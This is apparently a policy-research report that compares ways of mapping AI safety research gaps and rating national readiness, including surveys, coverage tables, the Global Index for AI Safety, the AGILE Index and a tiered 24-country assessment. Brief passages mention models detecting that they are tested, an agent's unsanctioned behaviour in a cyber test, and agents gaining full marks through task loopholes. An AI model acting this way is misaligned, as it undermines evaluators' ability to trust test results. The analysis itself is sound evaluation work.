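The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting and a shared draft, unlike a Delphi survey, which keeps its participants apart. The first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), started from the *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen other research agendas, including ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. For the 2026 edition, the drafters updated that text and sent it to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending a two-day meeting in Singapore in May. They then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments.

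The result sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling them after release, and making society more resilient. The contributors singled out priorities within these areas that had become more pressing over the past year. One is preventing and limiting misuse, especially cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery. Another is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and which the contributors estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. They want better ways to filter dangerous material out of training data and to remove dangerous knowledge from models in ways that are hard to reverse by retraining. They also want tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI systems.

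This is good evidence that a varied group of specialists considers these subjects worthwhile, but weaker evidence of a gap, because the contributors did not measure how much work each subject gets or needs. Drafting by comment also tends to favour subjects that nobody objects to. A contributor has to raise any subject that is missing from all the starting agendas, and a subject that contributors disagree about may end up in softer wording.

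The contributors consider the science on child sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature and say that the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and adoption. A funder who saw the subject on a list of research priorities and paid for another detection method might not address either obstacle.

### Rating research by importance and tractability

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked about specific lines of technical research, which is closer to what a funder needs. They divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 researchers rated at least one area.

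Respondents scored two statements about a research area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to get a measure they call promise, which has a maximum of 25.

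| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
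| Tests of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The rater counts in brackets matter as much as the scores. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have been 19.83 and it would have ranked third; with a 3, it would have ranked fifth at best. Agent monitoring ranks fourth, but its score is the most robust in the table because it had nine raters. O'Brien and colleagues say that the sample is small and that readers should treat the results as directional.

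The prominence of testing for dangerous capabilities is more believable than the exact order of the ranking, because such testing features in six of the ten most promising areas and so doesn't depend on one person's answer. The definition of tractability still shaped this result, since two years and $10 million suit a new test better than a long programme of basic science. Eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, including supply-chain security and some attempts to understand models' inner workings. These may need more money and time, and their low scores don't mean that a funder with $200 million should avoid them.

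O'Brien and colleagues recommend funding tests of dangerous capabilities partly because the work is "undercapitalized relative to risk". That may be true, but the survey scores can't establish it because respondents did not rate current spending. To identify a gap, a surveyor needs to know what work already exists, as well as how important and tractable the problem is.

### Coverage tables

A coverage table lists risks alongside the research, tools or rules that address each one. GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness) is a coverage table for tools. According to *AI safety solutions mapping*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai organised the project, which was due to be presented in Paris in February 2025. CeSIA, a partner in the project, drew up the categories of risks and solutions and automated part of the literature search.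 Other research groups helped review the literature, and outside experts check and add to the entries.

The table has eight areas of risk, including misinformation, criminal use and loss of control. It links each to methods that laboratories, companies and institutes have developed. The methods for malicious use include red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Monitoring for unusual behaviour is among those listed for loss of control. An official with a particular problem can use the table to see what tools exist. If the search was thorough, an empty row would suggest that nobody has yet developed methods for that risk.

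A filled row is harder to interpret. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cloned voices, but the banks that install it receive only a tenth of all fraudulent cloned-voice calls. It would stop about 9% of those calls, and perhaps fewer once fraudsters learn which banks to avoid. A table that records only whether a tool exists would still list one for fraud. Broad categories make this worse. In the 24-risk list, "weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to one person misusing a chatbot, and a tool for the second does nothing about the first. A table can also list one method twice or miss it altogether, because frameworks for reducing AI risk use inconsistent terms, as Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*.

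Policy documents raise the same difficulty. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks, declarations and company policies against 29 kinds of risk. A document got 0 if it ignored a risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it contained measures to reduce it, and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average over all 609 combinations of document and risk was 0.64, and only 2% scored 3. This scale is clearly better than a tick, because a sentence of concern in a preamble scores at most 1.

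The average is a poor summary of coverage, though. If each risk were covered by one enforceable law that scored 3 and the other 20 documents didn't mention it, the average would be 0.14. If all 21 documents only mentioned each risk, the average would be 1. The best score for each risk in each country would be more informative, since a resident of Brazil gets little protection from an EU law. Franklin also did the scoring alone, so the published excerpts behind each score are important for checking it.

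A much larger table covers more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Researchers at MIT had a language model rate from 1 to 3 how fully each document covers each of the 24 risks. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses these ratings, good coverage requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description. A document could meet that standard without creating an enforceable duty.

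The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that most of the documents are in English and come from the United States, and that the model tended to find coverage where there was little. The model put "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but the initiative's *AI Governance Map* tells readers not to use that finding because the model applied the category incorrectly. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are enough to help choose a model but too few to estimate its error rate for every risk.

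Comparing Franklin's scores with the Delphi results suggests one neglected subject. Economic and societal risks got almost no coverage in Franklin, while the Delphi expert panel kept inequality and power centralisation above 10% even with mitigations. One possible explanation, from the trade publication TechTarget, is that cyberattacks and weapons fit existing security rules and are clearly the responsibility of particular government bodies, whereas no single body is responsible for the effects of AI on jobs or the concentration of power. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because ordinary labour, tax and competition law barely appears in either table. AGORA includes only documents that directly address AI, and most of Franklin's documents were also written for AI.

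### Ranking four research areas

A surveyor who has ratings of importance and some measure of coverage may want to combine them into one ranking. The figures below are invented. Coverage is the share of the necessary work that already exists, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Research area | Importance | Coverage | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from AI incidents | 3.0 | 20% | 3.0 |
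| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.4 | 50% | 3.0 |
| Tests for biological risk | 4.8 | 60% | 4.5 |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 70% | 2.5 |

A simple formula multiplies importance by the uncovered share:

gap = importance × (1 − coverage)

For incident recovery, this gives 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.40, the largest gap of the four. The next table compares the result with those from two other reasonable formulas.

| Research area | Importance × uncovered share | Same, with importance numbered 0–4 | First formula × tractability |
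|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery from AI incidents | 2.40 (1st) | 1.60 (2nd) | 7.20 (2nd) |
| Monitoring of AI agents | 2.20 (2nd) | 1.70 (1st) | 6.60 (3rd) |
| Tests for biological risk | 1.92 (3rd) | 1.52 (3rd) | 8.64 (1st) |
| Interpretability | 1.17 (4th) | 0.87 (4th) | 2.93 (4th) |

Each formula ranks a different area first. The second column's result is the most troubling because it uses the same answers as the first. The only change is that the lowest rating counts as 0 instead of 1, which is arguably more sensible for an area of no importance. Multiplying ratings assumes that a 4 is worth twice as much as a 2, but respondents who tick "agree" or "disagree" haven't made that comparison. A different result is less surprising when tractability is included, because the formula then estimates where money would do the most good rather than where the gap is largest.

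Coverage is probably the least reliable input. If 30% of the necessary work on incident recovery existed instead of 20%, its score under the first formula would fall to 2.10, behind agent monitoring. Few surveyors could defend choosing one figure over the other, since they would first have to say how much work would be enough. Only interpretability's last place holds under all three formulas. Publishing the inputs and several rankings lets readers see which results are stable, whereas publishing only the first column hides a choice about whom to fund.

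### Who answers, and what they are asked

The Delphi organisers accept that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry about them more than their colleagues do. Letting participants rate only their own subjects may add to the problem, since people who have studied a risk for years seldom consider it minor. The organisers reply that telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They add that their estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is modest reassurance, because a risk estimated at 20% could still have a true figure of 2%.

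One question provides a partial check on whether other panellists share the specialists' worries, because all 272, whatever their speciality, could choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralisation second, with 23.5%, so worries about these two seem to be shared more widely. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. O'Brien and colleagues have no similar check. They mainly invited researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, so many respondents were in effect rating their own line of work.

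Critics sometimes object to a survey's organisers instead of its panel. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that the people behind an earlier survey of AI researchers belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about human extinction from AI. Katja Grace, one of the organisers, replied that such criticism was hard to head off, but that she had written at length about the counterarguments. Her writing bears on her own fairness but not on that of the survey questions, which outsiders can judge by reading them.

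The Delphi questions may have a bias of this sort. People who are unsure how to divide points among several boxes tend to spread them too evenly. A panellist with no idea who gave each of the five levels 20 points would have put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, close to the panel's highest figure. This bias can't fully explain the estimates, since they differ between risks and fall with mitigation, but it could have raised all of them. The organisers defend their vague description of "pragmatic mitigations". They feared that a more exact one, such as a percentage of GDP, would have anchored panellists on a number whose practical meaning even specialists couldn't judge.

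The organisers handled AI welfare, the possible interests of AI systems, more cautiously. The scale of harms covered only people and institutions, and panellists said they had struggled to apply it to this risk. The organisers therefore left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgement that it was unimportant. Other surveyors could usefully do the same, because readers can't tell from a low score alone whether the question suited the risk.

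The panel came from 37 countries, but its regional balance was poor. Of the 211 people whose region the organisers list, 167 were in North America or Europe, 17 in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. The Singapore Consensus has better representation from Asia, with five of the 14 members of its steering committee working at organisations based in Beijing or Shanghai. The Delphi organisers say they tried to recruit widely and suggest that a later study could reweight its sample. Reweighting this sample by population would not have solved the problem. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people, so its two respondents would each have carried almost a tenth of the result, and any risk that neither of them rated would have had no African ratings to weight.

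## Scoring countries on their readiness

Counting papers and polling experts can show where research is thin, but judging whether a country is prepared for AI risks also requires looking at its laws, regulators, testing bodies and emergency plans. Assessors have two main ways to combine this evidence into a rating. They can build a composite index by converting each fact into points, weighting the points and adding them into a single score. Or they can use a tier system, in which they set conditions for each grade and give a country the highest grade whose conditions it meets.

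Yi Zeng's team published the *Global Index for AI Safety*, a composite index, in February 2025. Zeng then co-led the World Internet Conference assessment of November 2026, which uses tiers, and five of his co-authors on the index belonged to its writing group. Because the two surveys share these people, any disagreements between them are more likely to come from their methods or dates than from who did the work.

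### From facts to points

Laws, papers and incidents come in different units, so the makers of an index start by putting them on a common scale, a step known as normalisation. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which describes Stanford University's ranking of national AI activity, uses the simplest method, min–max. On a scale from 0 to 100, the formula is:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

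Zeng's team measures how far each country is from the average instead. Its safety index refers readers to the AGILE Index, the team's broader survey of AI governance, for the details, and Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, give this formula:

score = 50 + 25 × (value − mean) ÷ standard deviation

They cut off any result below 0 or above 100. (Their text calls the divisor the variance, but dividing by a variance would make the scores depend on the units, so they presumably mean the standard deviation.)

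The choice matters most when one or two countries are far ahead of the rest. Suppose five countries have published 10, 20, 30, 40 and 4,000 safety papers. The last column of the table uses logarithms, which shrink large differences. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) also takes logarithms of counts in an index of AI systems and their producers.

| Safety papers | Min–max | Distance from the average | Logarithms |
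|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 28.9 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 37.7 | 44.8 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Under either of the first two methods, a country that increases its output from 10 papers to 40 gains less than one point. That is reasonable for an index of who produces the world's knowledge, but not for judging whether a government could find a few competent advisers at home, where the extra 30 papers may matter a great deal.

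Zeng and colleagues know about this problem and use an extra procedure, "percentile-fit normalization", for very uneven data such as incident counts. They standardise the scores, set a portion of them aside, standardise the rest and repeat until they have four groups. They don't clearly explain how large each portion is, so an outsider could not reproduce the scores from their description.

Both formulas implicitly use a peer standard because they compare countries with each other, so no score would change if every country doubled its safety research. Under the second formula, the average country scores about 50 however well or badly the whole group is doing.

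The next step is to combine the parts:

index = weight₁ × pillar₁ + weight₂ × pillar₂ + …

A pillar is a group of related measures. The pillars' weights add up to 1 and reflect a judgement about what matters. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), for instance, gives 60% to government policy, 10% to civil society and 30% to enabling conditions. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) objects to the subjective weights in another well-known ranking, which the media company Tortoise compiles for 62 countries.

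Equal weighting still requires a judgement about how to group measures into pillars. When surveyors average the measures in each pillar and then average the pillars, a measure that has a pillar to itself counts three times as much as one that shares a pillar with two others.

A pillar can also have more influence than its weight suggests. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) examined an index of governance in 48 African countries that averaged five pillars equally. Four of them each accounted for roughly 50% to 63% of the variation in the final scores, and the one on the rule of law accounted for 76%. (The shares overlap because countries that do well on one pillar tend to do well on others.)

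### What lifts a country in the Global Index for AI Safety

The United States came first in the *Global Index for AI Safety* with 76.0 points out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Peru came last with 15.8. The next table shows how much each part contributes to the score, assuming Zeng's team gave equal weight to each pillar and to each part within a pillar. For the parts of the last pillar, the table uses the split stated in the index.

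| Pillar | Parts | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; recorded AI incidents | 8.3% each |
| National institutions | An AI safety institute or similar body | 16.7% |
| Governance instruments | Laws; technical and policy frameworks | 8.3% each |
| Research | Papers; patents | 8.3% each |
| International participation | Government; industry; academia and civil society | 5.6% each |
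| Existential safety (planning for AI risks to humanity's survival) | Government strategy; grades of companies | 10%; 6.7% |

On these assumptions, having a national institute counts as much toward a country's score as all its papers and patents together. The results fit this weighting, as eight of the nine countries with an institute, out of 40 scored, take the top eight places. France, eighth with 54.5 points, was counted as having one because two public organisations had agreed to set up an evaluation centre. If that agreement earned full marks, France would have come twelfth without it.

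The ninth country is Argentina, which came thirteenth with 27.9 points, just ahead of Italy. It had taken part in none of the ten international activities that the index counts and had none of the laws or frameworks on the index's list. The same was true of Denmark, which also had no institute and scored 19.1. Argentina's institute is an Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The index's source is a government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime, which suggests that the unit uses AI for police work and does little to make AI safer. The index records only whether an institute exists, so Argentina got credit for the unit anyway, which may have raised its rank by more than a dozen places.

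The list of laws is a weaker part of the index. Zeng's team acknowledges that most of the laws it found concern cybersecurity or information security. The US entry, for example, is a cybersecurity bill that went before Congress in 2015. Yet no European country gets credit for the EU's AI Act, which had come into force six months before the index appeared, and five of the bottom seven countries are EU members.

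If the team scored laws as either 0 or 100, as it does for most laws in the AGILE Index, counting the Act would have added 8.3 points to Denmark's total, enough to lift it from 37th place to a tie with Russia for 16th. The summary lists New Zealand among the nine countries with both laws and frameworks, but the appendix shows no law for New Zealand and has Singapore as the ninth.

Small errors like these matter more in the long tail, where the countries ranked 13th to 22nd are within 2.1 points of each other. A change that would be trivial near the top can move a country nine places there. Zeng's team says it does not want to divide countries into paragons and laggards, but a chart that lists the scores in order makes that easy to do. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* reported the result as a national ranking. It also wrongly gave the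 8.3% of Saudi AI papers that deal with safety as the kingdom's share of the world's safety research. By the index's figures, Saudi Arabia accounted for 0.7% of the safety papers from the 40 countries.

### Losing points for recorded incidents

A country with more recorded AI incidents gets a lower score in the governance environment pillar. Zeng's team took the counts from the OECD's incident monitor, where the worldwide total rose from 366 in 2022 to 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in the first ten months of 2024. The tenfold rise from 2022 to 2023 probably reflects wider use of AI and more press attention as well as more harm.

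An index of readiness is supposed to show how well a country could cope, but the penalty for incidents can lower a country's score simply because it uses a lot of AI or because its journalists are free to report incidents. The penalty makes some sense as a measure of how urgently a country needs governance, which is how Zeng and colleagues justify it in the AGILE Index, where they call it risk exposure. A government with many incidents and few institutions does have a bigger problem than one with few of either.

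This scoring can also discourage governments from making incidents public. If a government opens a public reporting channel, the cases reach the OECD's monitor, and the country's score for incidents falls from 50 to 30, its total drops by 1.7 points on equal weights. That is more than the gap between the United States and the United Kingdom. The same government would do better in the World Internet Conference assessment, because a country needs published evidence that officials have handled a case to reach the top two tiers for incident reporting.

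The AGILE Index combines AI incidents and general readiness in one pillar, which can hide differences in readiness between countries. It subtracts the incident score from 100 and averages the result with a score for general governance, digital development and sustainable development. Most of its high-income countries do better on those general measures, but the high-income group averages 71 on the combined pillar, against 72 for the poorer countries. Zeng and colleagues attribute the poorer group's slight lead to lower exposure to AI risk. A surveyor could avoid this problem by publishing the incident count next to a separate readiness score.

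### Grades that few countries have

The existential-safety pillar has a different problem. Government strategy makes up 60% of it, and Zeng's team found no government strategy for existential safety in any of the 40 countries. The other 40% comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for companies' plans to prevent an existential disaster.

Only six companies had grades. Of the four American companies, Anthropic got a D+, OpenAI a D−, and Meta and xAI an F each. Google DeepMind, which the index treats as British, got a D, and China's Zhipu AI got an F. The other 37 countries had no graded company. If an F counts as zero, the pillar raised only the scores of the United States and the United Kingdom. Countries without a frontier developer had no way to earn points on it.

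Companies arguably belong on a map of where the danger comes from, because they build the systems that might cause a disaster and their home governments are best placed to supervise them. But the grades are hard to interpret as evidence of a country's readiness. Belgium and China get the same result, Belgium because it has no leading developer and China because its developer had no adequate plan.

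The index does not explain how it turned four American companies' grades into one score. On the usual American scale, a D+ is worth 32.5 out of 100, a D− 17.5 and an F nothing. The United States would get 32.5 if the index used the best grade and 12.5 if it used the average. That difference comes to 1.3 points in the overall index, nearly all of the American lead over Britain. With an average, the American score would also rise if Meta moved abroad.

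An updated index could draw on somewhat more data, because the institute's December 2025 edition also graded DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that DeepSeek's grades were among the worst possible. Most countries would still have no graded company.

### The AGILE Index and its different winner

The AGILE Index 2025 came out in July 2025, five months after the safety index, and also covers 40 countries. Its 43 indicators belong to 17 dimensions in four pillars: AI development, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness. It is based on the idea that governance should keep pace with AI development, so a country also earns points for supercomputers, private investment and public optimism about AI. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) groups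 it with other indices that each measure somewhat different things.

China ranked first and the United States second, although the same team's safety index had ranked the United States first and China third. The two results are compatible, but a score that rises when a country builds more data centres is of little use to a reader who wants to know how prepared countries are for dangerous AI.

Zeng and colleagues say that the United States lost first place mainly because of its more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of an executive order on AI safety. The arithmetic suggests that this can't have cost much. General AI law is one of three indicators in the legislation dimension, which is one of seven dimensions in one of four pillars. A fall from 100 to 50 on that indicator would take about 0.6 points off the total, so either the two countries were already very close or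 something else changed too. (The appendix still gives the United States as an example of a country that scores 100 on it.)

Incidents carry 12.5% of the total score because they are one of only two dimensions in their pillar, while all AI legislation together carries 3.6%. Probably no one chose these proportions deliberately.

When the team lacks data for an indicator and has no earlier figure to project forward, it estimates the missing value from the country's other scores in the same dimension or pillar. This keeps countries with patchy statistics in the index, but it means assuming that they do as well on the missing indicators as on the measured ones.

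### Tiers instead of points

The World Internet Conference assessors chose 24 countries with a range of incomes and approaches to governance, and also considered how much public information each offered. That probably made secretive governments less likely to be included, and the assessors warn against applying the results to other countries.

The researchers divided readiness into six dimensions and 22 secondary indicators, such as "standard-setting" or "incident reporting". Each indicator has between four and ten yes-or-no questions, for a total of 130 questions and 3,120 answers across the 24 countries. For each answer, the researchers recorded the supporting document, its date and its web address. Laws and institutions had to exist at the August 2026 cutoff, while actions, such as enforcement, exercises or published reports, had to date from January 2024 or later.

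Two of their scoring rules avoid problems in the earlier index. The first counts a law or other rule only if it is specifically about AI or mentions it explicitly, which excludes general cybersecurity laws. The second counts directly applicable EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy. These three countries therefore share many answers, so an item found in all of them may reflect a single EU decision.

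For each secondary indicator, the assessors checked the conditions for the highest of five tiers, S, then those for A, B and C, and stopped at the first that the country met. Countries that met none got a D. The conditions combine specific facts, so a country can't make up for a missing key fact by collecting minor ones. The assessors describe S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They gave no country a total score or a rank, and their chart lists countries alphabetically within income groups. (Anyone determined to have a ranking could still count the tiers.)

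### What the 24 countries have in place

| Dimension | Share of assessments in S or A | Most widespread | Least widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 countries) | Resources and capacity to implement (7) |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying and tracking risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
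| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

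Together these shares come to about 205 of 528 assessments, or 39%. The remaining indicators mostly fall in the middle. More than half of the countries reached S or A for laws and policies and for coordination between agencies. Just over 40% did so for independent verification, around 40% for incident response, and slightly under 40% for adversarial testing and for public participation. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for enforcing rules across borders, and about a quarter had them for dividing legal responsibility among developers, users and others. The dimension totals imply that eight or nine countries reached S or A for safety benchmarks, and eight or nine for training and public resources.

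The general pattern is believable, because governments find it easier to adopt a standard or join an international body than to build a team that can test a model. But the contrast between strong and weak indicators also depends on how hard the assessors made each tier to reach.

To get an A for standards, a country needs national AI standards, participating membership of the international standards committee on AI, and one supporting item, such as having published a standard since 2024. Adopting an international standard word for word qualifies, so a member country could meet all three conditions with one recent adoption. To get an A for deployment controls, a country needs a power to suspend or withdraw AI systems, legal requirements to go with it, and a case since 2024 in which an authority suspended, withdrew or restricted something. A country with excellent controls but no occasion to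 use them would not get an A. Sixteen countries get an A for standards and five for deployment controls, but because the conditions differ, these counts don't show that the world is three times as good at standards. Comparing countries on the same indicator is safer.

Some indicators also share evidence. A country can't get an A for either standards or international participation unless it belongs to the same standards committee, so two of the three most common strengths depend partly on that membership.

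The results are clearer for higher-income countries than for lower-income ones. The 13 high-income countries did best overall, especially on legal rules, safety research, testing, specialised bodies and compliance. The eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, had made progress on institutions, monitoring and response but were weaker on accountability and international coordination.

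Egypt, Ethiopia and India make up the lowest income group. They scored about the same overall as the upper-middle-income countries but were weaker in technical safety and accountability. Three countries are too few to support much of a conclusion, particularly when one of them is India. The group's share for technical safety comes from 12 assessments, so one country moving from B to A on one indicator would raise it by eight percentage points.

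The assessors also matched indicators to types of risk. For catastrophic risks, they selected safety research, adversarial testing, deployment controls, independent verification and cross-border warnings, and averaged the share of countries with stable arrangements across these five indicators. A country facing such a risk may need all five arrangements at once, and the average doesn't show how many countries have them all. Only five countries have stable deployment controls, so at most five have the full set, and possibly none do.

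### Many papers and no public body

Indicator 2.1, on safety research, has a rule that will surprise anyone who has just read a ranking of countries by papers.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A national safety research body or programme, dedicated government funding, an official method for assessing AI risk, and an official report since 2024 |
| A | The body or programme and the report, plus either the funding or the method |
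| B | The body or programme, the method or the report |
| C | Safety research by domestic institutions since 2024, or participation in international research or joint tests |
| D | Neither of the conditions for C, and nothing that would earn a B |

A country whose universities have published 3,000 safety papers since 2024 would get a C if its government had set up no research body, issued no method for assessing risk and published no report. A country with one paper would get the same grade. A country with 20 papers, a small national institute, an official risk assessment method and a report would get an A.

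In a composite index, the result would depend on the weights. Suppose the first country scores 90 for research and 0 for institutions, and the second scores 20 for research and 100 for institutions. With equal weights, the second country ranks higher, 60 to 45. If research counts for 70%, the first ranks higher, 63 to 44. The tier rule gives one result because the assessors have already decided that no number of papers can replace a public body.

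This rule assumes that research adds to a country's readiness only when the state can draw on it. That view is defensible because academics choose their own subjects, may have no access to confidential information about a model, and have no duty to answer when a minister needs same-day advice. The rule also avoids the problems of sorting and crediting papers, since a yes-or-no answer needs only one genuine example.

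The scoring rule probably goes too far in treating a country with 3,000 papers like a country with one. A government with hundreds of specialists nearby could set up an institute within months, while a government with none would have to train or recruit them. The rule also makes it easy to rise from C to B, because one official report is enough even if nobody in government acts on it. Government funding for safety research counts for surprisingly little, because it doesn't raise a country's universities above a C if nothing the government has set up qualifies as a national programme.

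Readers interested in scientific depth can look at the paper count alongside the tier. The two are more informative together, since many papers and a C would suggest that the country could improve quickly if its government decided to.

### A reporting channel without a legal duty

Indicator 3.2 scores countries on incident reporting. A country where reporting is voluntary gets a B if it has an official channel for companies to report AI incidents and officials have published records of cases they handled. An A also requires a formal duty to report.

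If the government also collected near misses, shared its information with other agencies and responded to incidents in public databases, it would have five of the six facts under this indicator but still get a B. Another country could get an A with only the channel, the duty and a single published case in 32 months, and "relatively stable arrangements" would overstate what that country has.

The assumption is that a voluntary reporting system will miss the incidents that matter most, because a company whose model has caused serious harm may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, lost customers or an investigation. A duty to report at least gives officials grounds to act when they learn of an unreported incident. Outsiders can also easily check whether a country has such a duty, but they can't judge whether a voluntary channel receives most of the reports it should.

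The argument is weaker for near misses. People may admit a mistake more readily when the law doesn't compel them and the report can't be used against them, and a near miss often leaves nothing for an inspector to find. A country could therefore learn more from a trusted voluntary reporting channel than from a law that produces a few carefully worded notices.

A bigger problem is that tier B covers very different countries. A country can earn a B for a busy voluntary channel, a web form that nobody has ever used, or a legal duty to report with no channel for doing so. A reader who sees only the tier might recommend a new law to all three, although the second needs users and the third needs an office to receive reports. The yes-or-no answers beneath the tiers are more useful for deciding what to do.

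### How much one answer can change

Surveyors who use tiers don't need to defend a set of numerical weights, but a single fact can move a country up two tiers. A country gets a B if it has a reporting channel, a legal duty, rules covering near misses and arrangements for sharing information, but no published case. If its regulator then publishes one case, the country meets every condition for S and skips A. In an index that weighted all 130 answers equally, the same publication would add less than one point out of 100.

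The assessors count a fact they can't find as a "No", so a country stays at B if its regulator handled ten incidents but published nothing. *Measuring What Matters* separates "No" from "Unknown" and calculates each score twice, first counting the unknowns as negative and then leaving them out. A developer with three positive answers, one negative and two unknown scores 50% by the first method and 75% by the second.

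The same idea would work for tiers. Assessors could give each country one tier based on what they have confirmed and another based on what it would get if the missing answers were positive. The country with no published case would then appear as "B, possibly S", and its government would know which document to publish.

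## Comparing the public bodies that test AI models

To learn whether a government could find a dangerous ability in a new model before its public release, one has to examine the bodies that test models. An index that gives Argentina's cybercrime unit as much credit as Britain's AI Security Institute can't show this, and neither can the 24-country assessment, which graded countries rather than testing bodies.

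### What a test requires

If a developer plans to release a model in four weeks, a government may want to find out before then whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. The testers need a legal mandate to spend public money and handle secret material. They also need access to the model, preferably without the filters that block dangerous requests. A test with the filters on measures how well they work and may miss an ability that somebody later unlocks.

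Public testing bodies need staff who can design realistic attack tasks and tell a real success from a lucky one, and AI developers pay such people well. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the British institute with hiring top technical staff despite offering less than the private sector.

The computing power used in a test affects the result. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that lower-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is. For example, a model with a 5% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once if the budget allows 10 attempts, and about a 99% chance if it allows 100.

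| Attempts the testers can afford | Chance of seeing at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

A body that can pay for one attempt will probably report that the model can't carry out the attack, while a body that can pay for 50 will probably report that it can. A well-funded criminal can also pay for 50. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may fail in the same way every time, so extra attempts usually help less than the table suggests. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that continues a test where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough.

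Secure facilities protect unreleased models from theft and the public from harm the models could cause. The institute has published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

Testers also need sound methods. An agent may get full marks by finding a loophole in the task, a problem the US testing body has covered on its research blog. Somebody therefore has to check how the agent reached its answer. Finally, the result has to reach someone who can act on it in time, such as the developer's safety team, a regulator or a minister.

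Strength in one of these requirements doesn't make up for the lack of another. A well-funded body without access can test only the models that anyone can download. Even excellent tests only inform readers if the results don't feed into any decision. This is a reason to compare testing bodies on each requirement separately instead of by a total score.

### Britain and the United States

The AI Security Institute is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. CAISSI was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the US government renamed it in the second half of 2026.

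The table draws mainly on the AI Security Institute's description of itself, the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST's page gives no budget, so the US figures come from Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece, and from Lee and Hedlin.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
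|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research on advanced AI risks and their solutions | Voluntary standards, security tests and assessments of foreign systems |
| Power to demand a model | None | None; works through voluntary agreements |
| Access before release | Agreements with the major frontier developers | Agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
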